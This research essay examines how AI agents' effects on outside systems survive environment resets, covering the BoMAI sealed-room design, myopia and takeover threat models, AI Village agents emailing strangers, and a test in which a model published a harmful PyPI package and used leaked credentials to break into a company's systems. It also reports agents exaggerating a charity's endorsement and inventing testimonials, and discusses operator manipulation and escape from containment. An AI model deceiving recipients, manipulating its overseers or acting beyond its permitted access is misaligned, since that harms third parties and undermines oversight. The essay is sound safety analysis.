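# Irreversible effects of AI agents on third-party systems that environment resets cannot undo

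## What a reset restores and what it leaves behind

An AI agent is a language model plus software that connects it to tools, so that it can act as well as write. The model reads a task, picks a tool, reads the result and picks again until the task looks finished. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to a programming agent, describes a request to fix failing tests, in which the model runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and edits the relevant files, and runs the tests again. A run is one launch of an agent on one task, from start to end. The operator is whoever runs the agent and can reset its environment, which may be a company, a research group or one person.

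A reset restores the agent's own environment (its files, memory and running processes) to a saved starting state. It normally ends an episode, the stretch of activity over which somebody scores the agent's actions. The term "episode" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and an episode might be a single game of chess. Most language-model agents follow the same pattern. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes the usual agent as one that takes a task, calls tools, delivers an answer or an action, and then resets. It notes that this is convenient for designers, who can check a single episode for safety and treat the past as irrelevant.

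Resetting the environment does not undo the emails an agent sent, the payments it made, or anything it published or changed on someone else's computer. How much that matters depends on what the operator wanted the reset to achieve.

### How an operator restores a saved image

A container is an isolated part of a computer in which programs can access only their own set of files. *Storage drivers*, a page in the documentation for the widely used container system Docker, describes those files as a stack of layers. The lower layers make up the image, which programs can read but not alter. Each new container adds a thin writable layer on top. When an agent edits a file that belongs to the image, Docker copies the file into the writable layer and applies the edit to the copy. Deleting the container deletes that layer and every change in it, so a new container from the same image starts with the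 original files. Any number of containers can share an image, and each needs its own file storage only once it writes something. Docker's example launches five containers from one 7.75-megabyte image.

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, so a saved copy can include working memory as well as files. E2B rents out such machines, called sandboxes, for agents to use. According to E2B's *Sandbox snapshots*, a snapshot captures both files and memory, and new sandboxes can start from exactly that state, including programs that were still running. *Filesystem-only snapshots* describes an option that saves only the disk, so resuming requires a reboot. Taking a full snapshot of a running sandbox drops its active network connections, and E2B has no way to save the state of the computers at the other end of those connections.

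Many agent products restore much less than this. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 12 systems by whether they restore the framework's records (such as the conversation and the list of finished steps), the project files, or the whole machine. A narrow reset leaves some changes in place even on the operator's own disk. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, rewinding does not undo changes that shell commands made to files, nor most edits by subagents, the helpers that a main agent launches. Docker volumes, which operators attach to keep data, are designed to remain after the container is removed.

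Local state is everything the operator's reset restores, and outside state is everything else, wherever it is stored. A notes file on a volume that the reset does not restore is outside state, even though the operator could delete it in a second. An irreversible effect is a change in outside state that the operator cannot undo alone.

### A morning's work, before and after

Suppose a bookshop asks an agent to arrange a reading. The agent has a file system, a mailbox, a payment tool and the shop's social media account. At nine o'clock the owner saves a snapshot. By noon the agent has added five names to the guest list, sent 45 invitations, paid a deposit of 300 euros for a hall and published an announcement. But it has booked and announced the 12th, and the author is coming on the 19th. The owner notices and restores the nine o'clock snapshot.

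| | Nine o'clock | Noon | After the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest list (file) | 40 names | 45 names | 40 names |
| Agent's notes and conversation | Empty | A record of the morning | Empty |
| Running programs | None | A script that checks for replies | None |
| Invitations in other people's inboxes | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Shop's bank balance | €2,000 | €1,700 | €1,700 |
| Hall's calendar for the 12th | Free | Booked | Booked |
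| Public announcement | None | Online, wrong date | Online, wrong date |
| People who expect a reading on the 12th | 0 | Everyone who read the news | Everyone who read the news |

The first three rows are local state and the rest is outside state. The mailbox has some of each. If the sandbox keeps its own folder of sent mail, the reset empties that folder, but the 45 copies stay with the people who received them. The shop then loses its record of sending them. The agent is also working at noon with information from nine o'clock. Wu and colleagues include this mismatch in their description of rollback, in which old internal state resumes while outside systems remain as they are now. If the agent is told again to arrange the reading, it may well pay a second deposit.

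Restoring the snapshot cannot undo any of this, but the owner can take compensating actions, which are new actions that offset an earlier one without erasing it. She can take the announcement down, though people who have read it may still remember it. She can also send 45 corrections and ask the hall to return the money, which the hall may or may not do.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort everything an agent does by this test. Reading a file changes nothing, and creating a file can be exactly reversed by deleting it. An email has no inverse, but a correction can make up for it, and a booked ticket can be cancelled for a fee. They reserve the word "irreversible" for actions that nothing can compensate for, such as a settled financial transaction or the deletion of data that nobody backed up. That is stricter than the definition above, which counts the wrongly dated email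 as irreversible even if a correction follows. The wider definition fits the question of resets better, because restoring the sandbox undoes neither the email nor the transaction. Zhai and colleagues add that a better planner or a more capable model would not help, since neither can unsend a delivered email.

### What resets normally miss

Most of the table's lower rows are records in outside services: a bank's ledger, a mail provider's servers, a social network, a hall's booking system. Ding and colleagues observe that payments and messages often cannot be literally undone because the agent does not own them.

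The last row covers what other people and AI agents remember. Some of the 45 guests will have told a friend or found a babysitter for the 12th, and no company has a database where anyone could correct that. If one guest's digital assistant read the invitation and saved the date to its memory, there is now a copy of the bookshop's mistake outside the bookshop's own systems.

Resets also normally leave out the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The weights usually sit on a server apart from the sandbox. If nobody is training the model, this makes no difference, because the next run uses the same weights. But training can continue after release. *Scheming AIs* (Joe Carlsmith, 2023), a study of whether models might fake good behavior during training, generally assumes that developers keep sampling users' interactions, assigning rewards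 to them and updating the weights. In that case, the bookshop's next run starts with the same 40 names but a slightly different model. A developer who has kept the old weights can restore them, so a change of weights may be outside state without being irreversible.

Makers of agent software warn their customers that resets don't undo changes to external services. Google's kit for building agents has a rewind function, but Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* leaves it to the developer to restore any external system that a tool has touched. Rewinding also does not reset data the agent stores at the level of the user or the whole application. The model "effectively forgets" the rewound steps, so it loses track of actions whose effects may persist. Anthropic states that actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems "can't be checkpointed" and directs users to permission settings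 instead. LangChain's framework LangGraph lets a developer replay an agent from a saved point, and LangChain's *Use time-travel* warns that requests to outside services will "fire again".

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects Google's warning and users' bug reports from 12 agent frameworks. Users reported that one framework sent emails twice and another charged customers repeatedly. Zheng and colleagues found no framework that guarantees an outside action will happen exactly once, and their own tests reproduced repeated payments after a restore. A LangGraph maintainer had confirmed the problem in that framework and acknowledged that its architecture makes it hard to fix. Bug reports are a rough measure, and some of these concern tools that fire twice without a restore, but they show that developers run into the problem in ordinary use. Researchers have been slower to address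 it. Ding and colleagues count only 27 works among their 435 that offer any way to roll back.

### Two jobs for one reset

Operators want resets partly to limit harm. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, the operator can restore it from the saved image. The demand is clear from a 2026 survey of businesses, cited by Wu and colleagues, in which 79 percent of respondents had reversed something an agent did.

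The other job is to remove the motive for long-range plans. A myopic agent cares only about results within its current episode. *Open Problems with Myopia*, by Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, illustrates this with a toy case in which an agent can press a button that gives it 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. A myopic agent presses the button. An agent that leaves it alone gives up a point now to do better later. This disposition worries safety researchers because such an agent might also behave well under observation now in order to get its way later.

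Reset-enforced myopia is a plan to keep an agent myopic by ensuring that nothing it does in one episode survives into the next. If an agent wants a high score and the reset really does restore everything, it gains nothing by hiding money at the end of an episode, because the money will be gone when the next one starts. It has no reason to resist a shutdown after scoring, since that cannot lower its score. Any instructions it leaves for a successor are erased with the rest of the disk. All of these projects would also take time away from raising the current score. Training favors myopia too, since an agent cannot learn from rewards to invest if investing never raises its reward.

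*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) gives a tighter version of the argument in four steps, for an agent on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent chooses its actions only to maximize reward in the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, which ends the episode. By then it has received all of that episode's reward. Therefore no effect on the outside world is "instrumentally useful" to it. The argument requires only that outside effects come too late to change the episode's reward, so it holds even if those effects are never undone. The second step fails for an agent with a mailbox, because its emails go out during the episode and replies can arrive before it ends.

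Even with a perfect reset, the plain argument covers only what happens after the episode. Carlsmith points out that a model that cares about nothing beyond the episode can still pretend to be harmless if humans would otherwise shut it down partway through, and in a long episode this can look a lot like long-term scheming.

A model's goals can also differ from what training rewards. In Carlsmith's example, a model rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes could develop the goal of collecting gold coins over all time, because that goal may earn just as much reward in those ten minutes. Xu and Hubinger likewise hold that myopic training is not sufficient for myopic cognition.

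Carlsmith also distinguishes two meanings of "episode". One is a natural-looking unit that developers have decided to call an episode, such as one conversation with a user. The other is the span of time over which training punishes the model for failing to optimize. Even with a reset between conversations, that span can be longer than one conversation if something the model did in one can change its reward in another.

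An irreversible effect always defeats the first of the two jobs, as far as that effect goes. The guests have the wrong date, and restoring a snapshot won't change that. The effect can defeat the second job only if there is a return path, a route by which outside state changed in one run affects what the same run, a parallel run or a later run can achieve. If a guest reads the invitation, forgets it and never answers, the email is still irreversible, but it won't affect how well any run does, and an agent pursuing a high score has nothing to gain from having sent it.

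The announcement, by contrast, wins the shop new followers, so a run next month reaches more people with its first post. A second agent working for the shop at the same time may come across the announcement within minutes, with no reset in between. If the owner rewinds the agent at 11:00 and lets the run continue, a reply may arrive at 11:30 to an email the agent has no record of sending. In each case, something done before a reset, or outside its reach, changes what an agent can achieve afterwards. Whether training would teach the agent to plan for this depends on whether the later reward reinforces the behavior that made it possible.

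All of this assumes an agent that pursues a score. An agent that has somehow acquired a goal in the outside world, such as keeping bookshops full for years to come, does not need a return path from the lasting effect to its score, because the effect is itself the goal and the reset does not undo it.

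## Boxed myopic AI, a design that seals the agent in a room

The four-step argument about a sealed room comes from Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a design that Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) described in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, two years before the longer paper. Nobody could run BoMAI as written, because its algorithm has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. But it is the clearest attempt to use the end of an episode to take away an agent's ambition, and Cohen and colleagues state their assumptions precisely enough that one can remove them one by one.

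The design addresses reward hijacking. A capable reinforcement learner might find that it can get more reward by taking control of whatever delivers the reward, and neutralizing anyone who might interfere, than by doing its task. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same argument and adds that such an agent would have to wait until it had a workable takeover plan, because humans who noticed the tampering would shut it down. An agent has a reason to wait only if it cares about rewards that arrive much later.

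### One room, one door

The computer in BoMAI's room has no connection to the outside. At each step, the agent displays a short text on a screen, and the operator reads it, types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has a fixed number of steps and a time limit. While the door is closed, no information can leave the room.

Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves. The computer assigns zero reward to the remaining steps, so an agent that gets its operator to leave at step 3 of 20 receives nothing for the other 17. The operator can then leave. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, at which point the door locks again.

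Cohen and colleagues put a human operator in the room to reward the agent, not to guard it. They would use an automatic scorer for simple tasks, but nobody knows how to program a reward for, say, a promising research agenda.

### What an action can reach

A causal diagram draws an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. Simplified, BoMAI's diagram has two chains:

- During an episode: action → room → reward in the same episode
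- Between episodes: room → outside world → room in the next episode → reward in the next episode

No arrow runs from the room to the outside world while the door is shut, so any reward that an action changes by way of the outside world belongs to a later episode, which BoMAI does not count. In episode $i$, which has $m$ steps, it picks the plan with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)}$$

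where $r_{(i,j)}$ is the reward at step $j$. The sum stops at the last step before the door opens.

Cohen and colleagues describe this using a term from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019). An agent has an intervention incentive on something if changing it would help the agent reach its goal. Someone who wants to get fit has no such incentive on dirty gym clothes. Exercise makes them dirty, but dirtying them some other way won't make anyone fitter. Weaker gravity might help, but nobody can arrange it, so that incentive is not actionable. For BoMAI, the outside world before an episode is like gravity because it affects the reward but the agent can no longer change it. The outside world after the episode is like the gym clothes because the agent's actions may change it, but changing it doesn't help the agent earn reward.

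An agent is "unambitious" if making the outside world one way rather than another does not help it get reward. This definition does not cover the agent's effects on the operator, who is inside the room. An early draft called the agent "benign". Wei Dai objected, in a comment on Michael Cohen's discussion post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), that the agent would still manipulate the operator's mind for maximum reward if it could. Cohen agreed that nothing in the design protects the operator, and the published title uses "unambitious" instead.

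### What the theorem needs

Outside plans have to be useless to the agent, and the agent has to believe that they are. BoMAI starts out ignorant and learns using a huge collection of world-models, which are programs that predict the operator's replies and rewards. It gives more weight to the models that predict well, and at the start of each episode it plans with the most probable one. In some episodes, a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses all the actions instead. This happens more often when the agent expects to learn more from it.

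In their first main result, Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least about as much reward per episode as the mentor would, and that the chance of it calling in the mentor falls towards zero. They assume that the models BoMAI considers include the true world, and that the ways of acting it considers for the mentor include the mentor's actual one.

Making BoMAI safe takes more than a sealed room, because its rewards are "set in silicon". Suppose one candidate model treats the reward as the number the operator types, and another treats it as the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models have predicted every reward correctly, so BoMAI cannot tell from experience which is right. But an agent planning with the second model might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the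 stored number. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a "nice" causal diagram does not guarantee a nicely behaved agent.

The remedy is to make the second kind of model less probable from the start. Each model has a limited number of memory cells, $\ell$, during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Its starting weight includes a factor $\beta^{\ell}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is one half, ten extra cells make a model 1,024 times less probable. A model that treats the outside world as frozen while the door is closed can compute outside events after the episode, when memory is unlimited. A model in which this episode's rewards depend on what its actions cause outside has to compute those events during the episode, which should take more cells.

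The Space Requirements Assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model of this ambitious kind uses more memory than a perfectly accurate model needs. Cohen and colleagues prove that if this assumption is true and nobody has tampered with the computer, then with a probability that approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0, BoMAI will reach an episode after which it never again plans with an ambitious model.

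The evidence for the assumption is thin, as the researchers acknowledge. They looked at ten simple control tasks and games on a public leaderboard and, for each, picked the smallest neural network that scored above the median. These networks were generally wider for larger environments, ranging from 8 to 1,600 units. But two versions of one walking task, both described by 24 numbers, needed 400 and 1,600 units, so something besides size matters. A proper test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, and the researchers had found no data on that.

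The theorem also doesn't establish when the safe episode will come. A commenter on Cohen's post asked for a bound for an earlier version of the proof, since one bad episode could be enough for disaster, but Cohen had none. The published papers offer an informal argument that the agent will quickly learn that an open door means no more reward, especially if the mentor demonstrates it. The agent should learn this long before it knows enough about a world it never sees to make elaborate plans there. This guess about the order in which an agent learns things seems plausible to me, but it is not part of the proof.

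### The operator walks out with the answer

BoMAI keeps the record of every earlier episode and learns from it, and the operator leaves with whatever the agent said and may act on it for years, so ending an episode does not restore anything to its earlier state. Cohen wrote in the discussion that side effects of events in the box "are the only reason it's useful". He imagined sending in an eminent cancer researcher to ask for a research proposal. The researcher would leave to test it and come back knowing more even if it failed. If the proposal led to a published trial, wiping the computer would not undo the publication.

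Reset-enforced myopia depends on erasure. BoMAI instead requires that the agent's objective not extend beyond the room, and that the agent's actions cannot affect the room by way of the outside world during the episode.

### Changing one thing at a time

If the agent has an email account, the second condition fails because replies can arrive before the door opens. A reply from the operator's manager, for example, might tell the operator to award full marks. The agent still maximizes only the current episode's reward, but influencing the outside world is now a way to increase it. The theorem fails too, because the episode's reward now depends on what the agent's messages cause outside. The perfectly accurate model is therefore ambitious, and the Space Requirements Assumption would require it to use more memory than itself, which is impossible.

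Blocking replies would not be enough if someone who reads an outgoing message can reach the room. A news broadcast into the room is a milder change, since the agent cannot influence the news. The causal argument still holds, but the memory penalty is less effective because an accurate model now has to track outside events during the episode anyway. It may therefore need little extra memory to include the effects of the agent's actions.

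Suppose there is no email and two rooms run at once, each with its own agent, operator and door. The first operator leaves while the second room is still busy. If each agent counts only its own rewards, both conditions still hold, because the first agent's rewards are final and the second room's rewards don't count toward its total. But if the developer credits each agent with the total from both rooms, the first agent still has rewards to come after its own door opens. It then has an incentive to send its operator on an errand, provided the errand can affect the second room. This breaks the assumption that all of an agent's rewards are settled when its door opens. A shared door would restore that assumption. Cohen and colleagues propose something similar for AI debate, in which two agents argue opposite sides before a human judge. They put all three in one room and make both agents lose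 if the door opens early.

A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* suggested that an agent might write something that leads people to rerun its current episode elsewhere, many times and with high rewards, if it thinks it could be one of those copies. Cohen conceded that a world-model could represent rewards this way, but replied that the operator would still have to leave the room first, and that experience would rule the model out if the copies' observations or rewards ever differed.

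Finally, suppose the operator returns with changed beliefs. The design still holds, because the diagram already allows the room in one episode to depend on an outside world that earlier episodes helped shape. An operator whom the agent charmed on Monday may reward it more generously on Tuesday, but BoMAI does not plan for this on Monday because Tuesday's rewards don't count toward Monday's objective. All the protection now comes from that objective. If the agent gave Tuesday's rewards even a small positive weight, it would have a reason to influence what the operator remembers. Wiping the computer on Monday night would not help, because the operator's memory is outside state.

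The agent may well charm its operator without any such plan. Cohen thought it plausible that an agent seeking reward within one episode would make its operator devoted to it, because a devoted operator would give it high rewards. The agent would have no use for that devotion after the episode, but the operator would still feel it after leaving the room.

### Objections and replies

Many critics doubted that a sealed agent would be worth having. BoMAI earns reward for answers that convince the operator before the door opens, even if they are wrong. Wei Dai gave the example of someone who describes their symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If they do, the agent earns more reward by answering no, because a patient who rushes to hospital stops giving rewards. Cohen replied that the design suits only tasks an operator can score without leaving. He agreed that the operator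 could give a single reward that ends the episode, which removes the agent's motive to keep people in the room. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano added that people who rely on answers that merely look good would fall behind rivals with less restricted AI advisers.

Cohen and colleagues answer that a wrong but convincing proposal is a failure people can learn from. A team can discover the flaw, return, and ask for the best case against the next proposal. Wei Dai pointed out that this counterargument would also be optimized only to convince, so the team would need a counterargument to it, and so on, in an exponentially growing tree of arguments. Cohen granted this but expected the operators to get better at spotting bad reasoning over time. The 2021 paper also describes a variant meant to reward understanding. At the end of an episode, the operator estimates how likely some event is,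 and the agent's objective is for that estimate to match what happens.

Another commenter expected owners to switch off the safeguards and run the system continuously in the real world. Cohen thought they would not if they believed this would wipe out humanity. He also said his algorithm added no new temptation, but the existing temptation is already strong. The bookshop's agent from the earlier example would be nearly useless in this room, because it could draft an invitation but the owner would have to carry it out and send it herself.

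The operator is also the way harm could get out. Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail, in which the agent demands reward and threatens damage outside. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing. Wei Dai worried more about an operator who leaves the room persuaded of a bad but infectious idea and spreads it. Cohen answered that nothing in the agent's objective selects for harm outside, so a catastrophe would have to be an accident, and that a second person could watch the operator for signs of manipulation. Wei Dai countered that patching the design after each failure and trying again gives such accidents more chances to happen. I find Wei Dai more convincing here, because the proof is about what the agent has reason to aim at, and this harm could happen without the agent aiming at it.

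Physical leaks are a separate worry because, like the email account, they would let the agent affect the world outside the room. Cohen and colleagues propose a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage to block radio waves. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation. They rate the risk to the operator as much smaller than a coal miner's. They also consider signalling by blocking neutrinos, but dismiss it because a human body stops only about one every few years.

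One commenter still would not trust the box with a superintelligent agent, which might understand physics better than its builders do. The commenter thought the real protection was that manipulating the operator is easier than breaking out, so making the operator harder to fool would make the box more dangerous. Cohen disagreed. He thought unknown ways of sending information were very unlikely, and he held that the agent lacks outside goals if and only if the box is secure, so his safety case depends heavily on the box being secure.

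A real system might not have BoMAI's objective. BoMAI maximizes the current episode's reward because that calculation is part of its definition. A trained neural network has no such instruction, and, as Carlsmith's gold-coin example showed, it can earn high reward while pursuing a longer-term goal. Cohen expected engineers to replace BoMAI's impossible calculations with approximations, and said they would have to check whether each one broke the safety argument. He thought an approximation would be most likely to break it by introducing learned optimizers, which are processes that arise inside a system during training and pursue goals of their own. He left that research for later. Cohen and colleagues compare their design to minimax, an exact but impractical method for playing games that preceded strong game-playing programs. A developer who put an ordinary trained model in the sealed room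 today would still need to find out what the model was trying to achieve.

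## Emails and public posts that could not be recalled

The AI Village is a public experiment that the non-profit Sage began in April 2025. Its agents send their own messages, whereas BoMAI's operator would have carried every message out of the room in person. Each agent has a computer, internet access and a Google account, and they share a group chat in which they work on whatever goal Sage has set. Sage gives them working email accounts to see how well they handle real-world tasks such as running a shop, so their emails go to real people.

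### Three hundred attempts

Over two weeks in autumn 2025, four Claude models in the Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that the agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. The agents wrote to charities because Sage had asked them to reduce global poverty and one of them had built a web tool that checks whether someone qualifies for benefits. They wrote to journalists about a daily puzzle they had cloned from a *New York Times* game.

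Most of the emails contained false statements. Heifer International, the only charity that answered, turned the tool down in separate replies to two of the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the group that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this counted as "social proof". Later emails told other charities that Heifer found the tool valuable, had adopted it, or was deploying it around the world. Claude Opus 4.1 repeated the boast even though it had understood its own rejection and noted it in its memory file, next to Sonnet's claim. The emails about the puzzle included invented testimonials and user numbers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, sent seven emails, all of them truthful by Tekofsky's account.

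Heifer's refusals are a small example of how the effects of agents' emails can return to the agents. The emails drew replies, which the agents then used in dozens of further emails. Wiping the agents' memory files would have removed the note about social proof but left the two refusals in the mailboxes, where agents in a later run could misread them again.

The recipients were left with written claims that Heifer used a tool it had rejected. Tekofsky mentions no corrections. Sage could have sent one to each recipient in an afternoon, since there were only a few dozen, but that would have meant another unsolicited email from the project. Heifer could also have objected, but only if someone told it what the agents were claiming.

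### Thank-you notes at Christmas

On 22 December 2025, Sage gave ten agents a new goal of doing as many random acts of kindness as possible by the end of the week. The opening message, which Sage's website reproduces in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), told them that an act counted only if the person confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents could therefore score only through effects on the outside world that came back in time to be counted, which BoMAI's sealed room rules out.

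According to AI Digest, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you notes to developers and educators. They mostly counted the emails in their Sent folders, which they could check right away. The site's day-by-day account is a summary by another Claude model and comes with a warning about possible inaccuracies. It lists one running tally of 157 acts by Christmas Day and a single clearly warm reply, from a chair-caning business.

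One of the notes that day went to Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go, who posted it on Bluesky with a furious, obscene reply to the people responsible. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, answered his note with the word "Stop". The programmer Dan Abramov wrote back that spamming people is not a kindness, and asked for confirmation that the agents had discussed this. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, noted that some people blamed Anthropic because the email bore the name of its model, although Anthropic had nothing to do with the experiment.

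On 26 December, Sage instructed the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. Later that day, it also barred them from posting comments or proposing code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Adam Binksmith, who co-created the Village, told Willison that he thought the emails had wasted little of anyone's time, but that Sage probably should have acted when the agents began writing to charities. Willison objected to letting agents write to strangers without a human reading each message first. He initially preferred switching off their accounts, but then realized that an agent with an open web browser could sign up for a new one, so Sage would need an instruction anyway.

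The new rule could only affect later emails. It also made it harder for agents to apologize for earlier ones, since apologizing to someone who had never replied would break the rule. Any apology was up to the people at Sage.

### Why a delivered email stays delivered

Email passes between organizations under a set of rules called SMTP, and the current standard is RFC 5321, *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008). The sender's server connects to the recipient's server, names the sender and the recipients, and transmits the text. If the receiving server accepts the message, it replies with the code 250, which marks a "formal handoff of responsibility". The receiving server must then deliver the message, pass it on, or report that it failed. It must not lose the message for a frivolous reason, such as a later crash of the server.

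A sender can abandon a message partway through sending it, but SMTP has no command for recalling one that another server has accepted. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025), a proposed replacement for the standard of the same name, keeps that standard's sentence about the handoff.

These rules exist so that people can rely on mail to arrive. They also mean that an operator trying to undo an agent's actions cannot change or remove a delivered email by changing or deleting the sent copy. Because failures must be reported, a sender normally learns when an address does not exist, as with most of the Village's 300.

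Gmail, which the Village agents use, lets a sender undo an email for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, depending on a setting described in Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. After that, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*, there is no other way to recall it. Pike's screenshot shows the thank-you note about four hours after it arrived, well past that limit. Microsoft's personal email service delays sending for 5 or 10 seconds so that the user can cancel, and a message that has left is "out of your control", according to *Recall an Outlook email message*. An operator could use a longer delay as a safeguard, provided that someone looked at the message in the meantime.

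Email can sometimes be recalled within an organization. If the sender and recipient both have Microsoft 365 accounts there, the sender can request a recall, and the system then deletes the original from the recipient's mailbox, according to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*. The organization's administrators decide whether recall is available and whether it applies to messages that have already been read. When Microsoft moved the feature to its own servers in 2023, it reported an average success rate of over 90 percent, up from 40 percent for the older version. It ruled out recalling messages sent to other organizations "for privacy and legal reasons".

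An agent's email to a colleague can be easier to undo than an email to a stranger. A company that runs both mailboxes may be able to delete every delivered copy on its own, although a colleague who has read the email still knows what it said.

In July 2026 Microsoft extended recall across organizations, with a rollout due to start in mid-August. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) explains that the feature is off by default. An organization that turns it on lists the outside organizations it trusts, and recall requests from any others fail. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) describes how, when a user recalls a message, the system deletes the copies inside the user's own organization and sends the other organizations a request to delete theirs. This makes it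 easier to undo an email sent to a partner organization, but the recipient's organization still has to permit it. Microsoft excludes messages to and from Gmail accounts.

### Four sessions, one email

Sage publishes detailed logs of what its agents do, and Willison used them to reconstruct how the email to Pike came about. Claude Opus 4.5 operated Gmail the way a person does, by clicking and typing, in short sessions at its computer. Three of these ended before the email was ready:

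| Time of the log entry on 25 December (UTC) | State of the email |
|---|---|
| 18:37 | Pike's address typed |
| 18:39 | Subject line added |
| 18:42 | Six paragraphs of text added, "Send" not clicked |
| 18:43 | Sent |

After each unfinished session, the agent posted a status message listing the fields it had filled in and noting that the email had not been sent. The next session continued the half-written email. The agent checked whether the task was complete by counting the messages in its Sent folder. When the count rose from 58 to 59, it declared the act of kindness complete and began looking for someone else to thank.

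The logs show no sign that Sage restored the agent's computer between these sessions, so the agent was continuing its work normally, not recovering it after a reset. But the agent also relied on its Gmail folders, which are stored on Google's servers, so the Sent folder could have served as a memory even after a reset. If, at 18:42, Sage had restored the computer to that morning's snapshot and deleted the status messages, a new session could still have opened the mailbox and found the 58 emails already sent, along with any draft Gmail had saved. Two minutes later, it would have found 59 sent emails, with Pike's at the top.

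That record can also prevent harm. Without one, the bookshop's agent might have sent its 45 invitations twice. Opus 4.5 made a similar mistake in the Village on 27 November 2025, when it replied again to several comments under its first public post without realizing it had already answered them. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an essay about the Village, explains that the agents know what they did earlier only from the text in front of them and their memory files. An operator who wiped the mailbox along with the computer would close this return path, but would also erase van Rossum's "Stop" and the list of people the agents had already thanked, so the next run might thank them all again.

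Mailboxes also receive messages while no agent is running. In June 2025, Village agents were organizing an event and contacted Schiavo. She recalls in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she offered to help and sent three emails within 24 hours, unaware that the agents were offline. An email from one session had led to an offer of help for a later one, and that offer would have stayed in the inbox through any restoration of the agents' computers. Sage's accounts do not describe any training on the results, so these cases show that email can carry effects from one session to another, but they are not evidence that an agent has learned to plan around this.

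### A package that was public for an hour

Unlike an email, a public post can reach anyone. Anthropic disclosed a serious case in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). Before releasing a model, the company tests how well the model can attack computers by having it retrieve a secret from a made-up organization. In one test, the instructions said that Claude Mythos 5 was in a simulation with no internet access, but the model had real internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the test.

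During the exercise, the model published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The scanner leaked some of the company's credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's systems. This was one of several intrusions that Anthropic found in its tests.

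The model had not chosen this company and, according to Anthropic, had no information that it existed. In a later, fuller assessment, Anthropic wrote that it believed all 15 systems belonged to security vendors that install unfamiliar packages on purpose, in isolated environments. That made the harm much smaller than it could have been, but this was luck, since any programmer who found the package could have installed it.

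PyPI's own security systems made the first repair by taking the package down. Anthropic began to review its transcripts only on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed an incident in its own testing, and on 27 July it told the affected organizations, which had not noticed anything. The session had timed out while the model was preparing another package. The timeout may have prevented a second round, but it could not undo what the first had done on other people's machines.

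An agent that takes the internet for a simulation has reason to regard every effect as temporary, because somebody will presumably delete the simulated registry and companies when the exercise is over. In July, Anthropic reported that the model had believed the internet was a simulation, but the later assessment withdrew this claim. Anthropic now thinks it inferred too much from what the model wrote about its own beliefs, and describes the model's reasoning as biased towards whatever allowed it to continue.

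In one of the experiments behind this change of mind, researchers showed separate copies of the model the results its tools had returned during the exercise, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79 percent of these results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly recognized such a sign at about 1 percent of its actions.

In the other experiment, researchers restarted the run just before the model committed to publishing and added evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that it might be real in 88 percent of the reruns, compared with about 11 percent without the evidence. Yet it acted outside the test environment about as often as before, roughly 45 percent of the time. Only a direct statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and even then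 it looked for a simulated place to publish in 22 percent of the reruns.

Anthropic cautions that edited transcripts may not reproduce how a model behaves in a complete run. Still, the results count against any plan that relies on the agent to notice when its actions start to have permanent effects. This model could recognize the evidence when shown it in isolation, but stronger evidence changed what it wrote more than how it acted.

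### Originals and copies

Emails and public posts call for different kinds of repair. An agent chooses whom to email, and its Sent folder lists the recipients, so Sage could in principle have contacted everyone who received a thank-you note, but it could not remove the notes from their inboxes. A public post has one original, which the site's operator can delete, as PyPI did, immediately stopping further downloads. But anyone can read a post while it is up, and the publisher often does not know who did.

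Anthropic has a count of the systems that ran the package, but it may not include people who saved the file without running it. Security vendors may well have kept a copy, since they study such files. Deletion also does not undo what a reader has already done with the original. Removing the package from PyPI could not make the security company's credentials secret again, and only that company could replace them.

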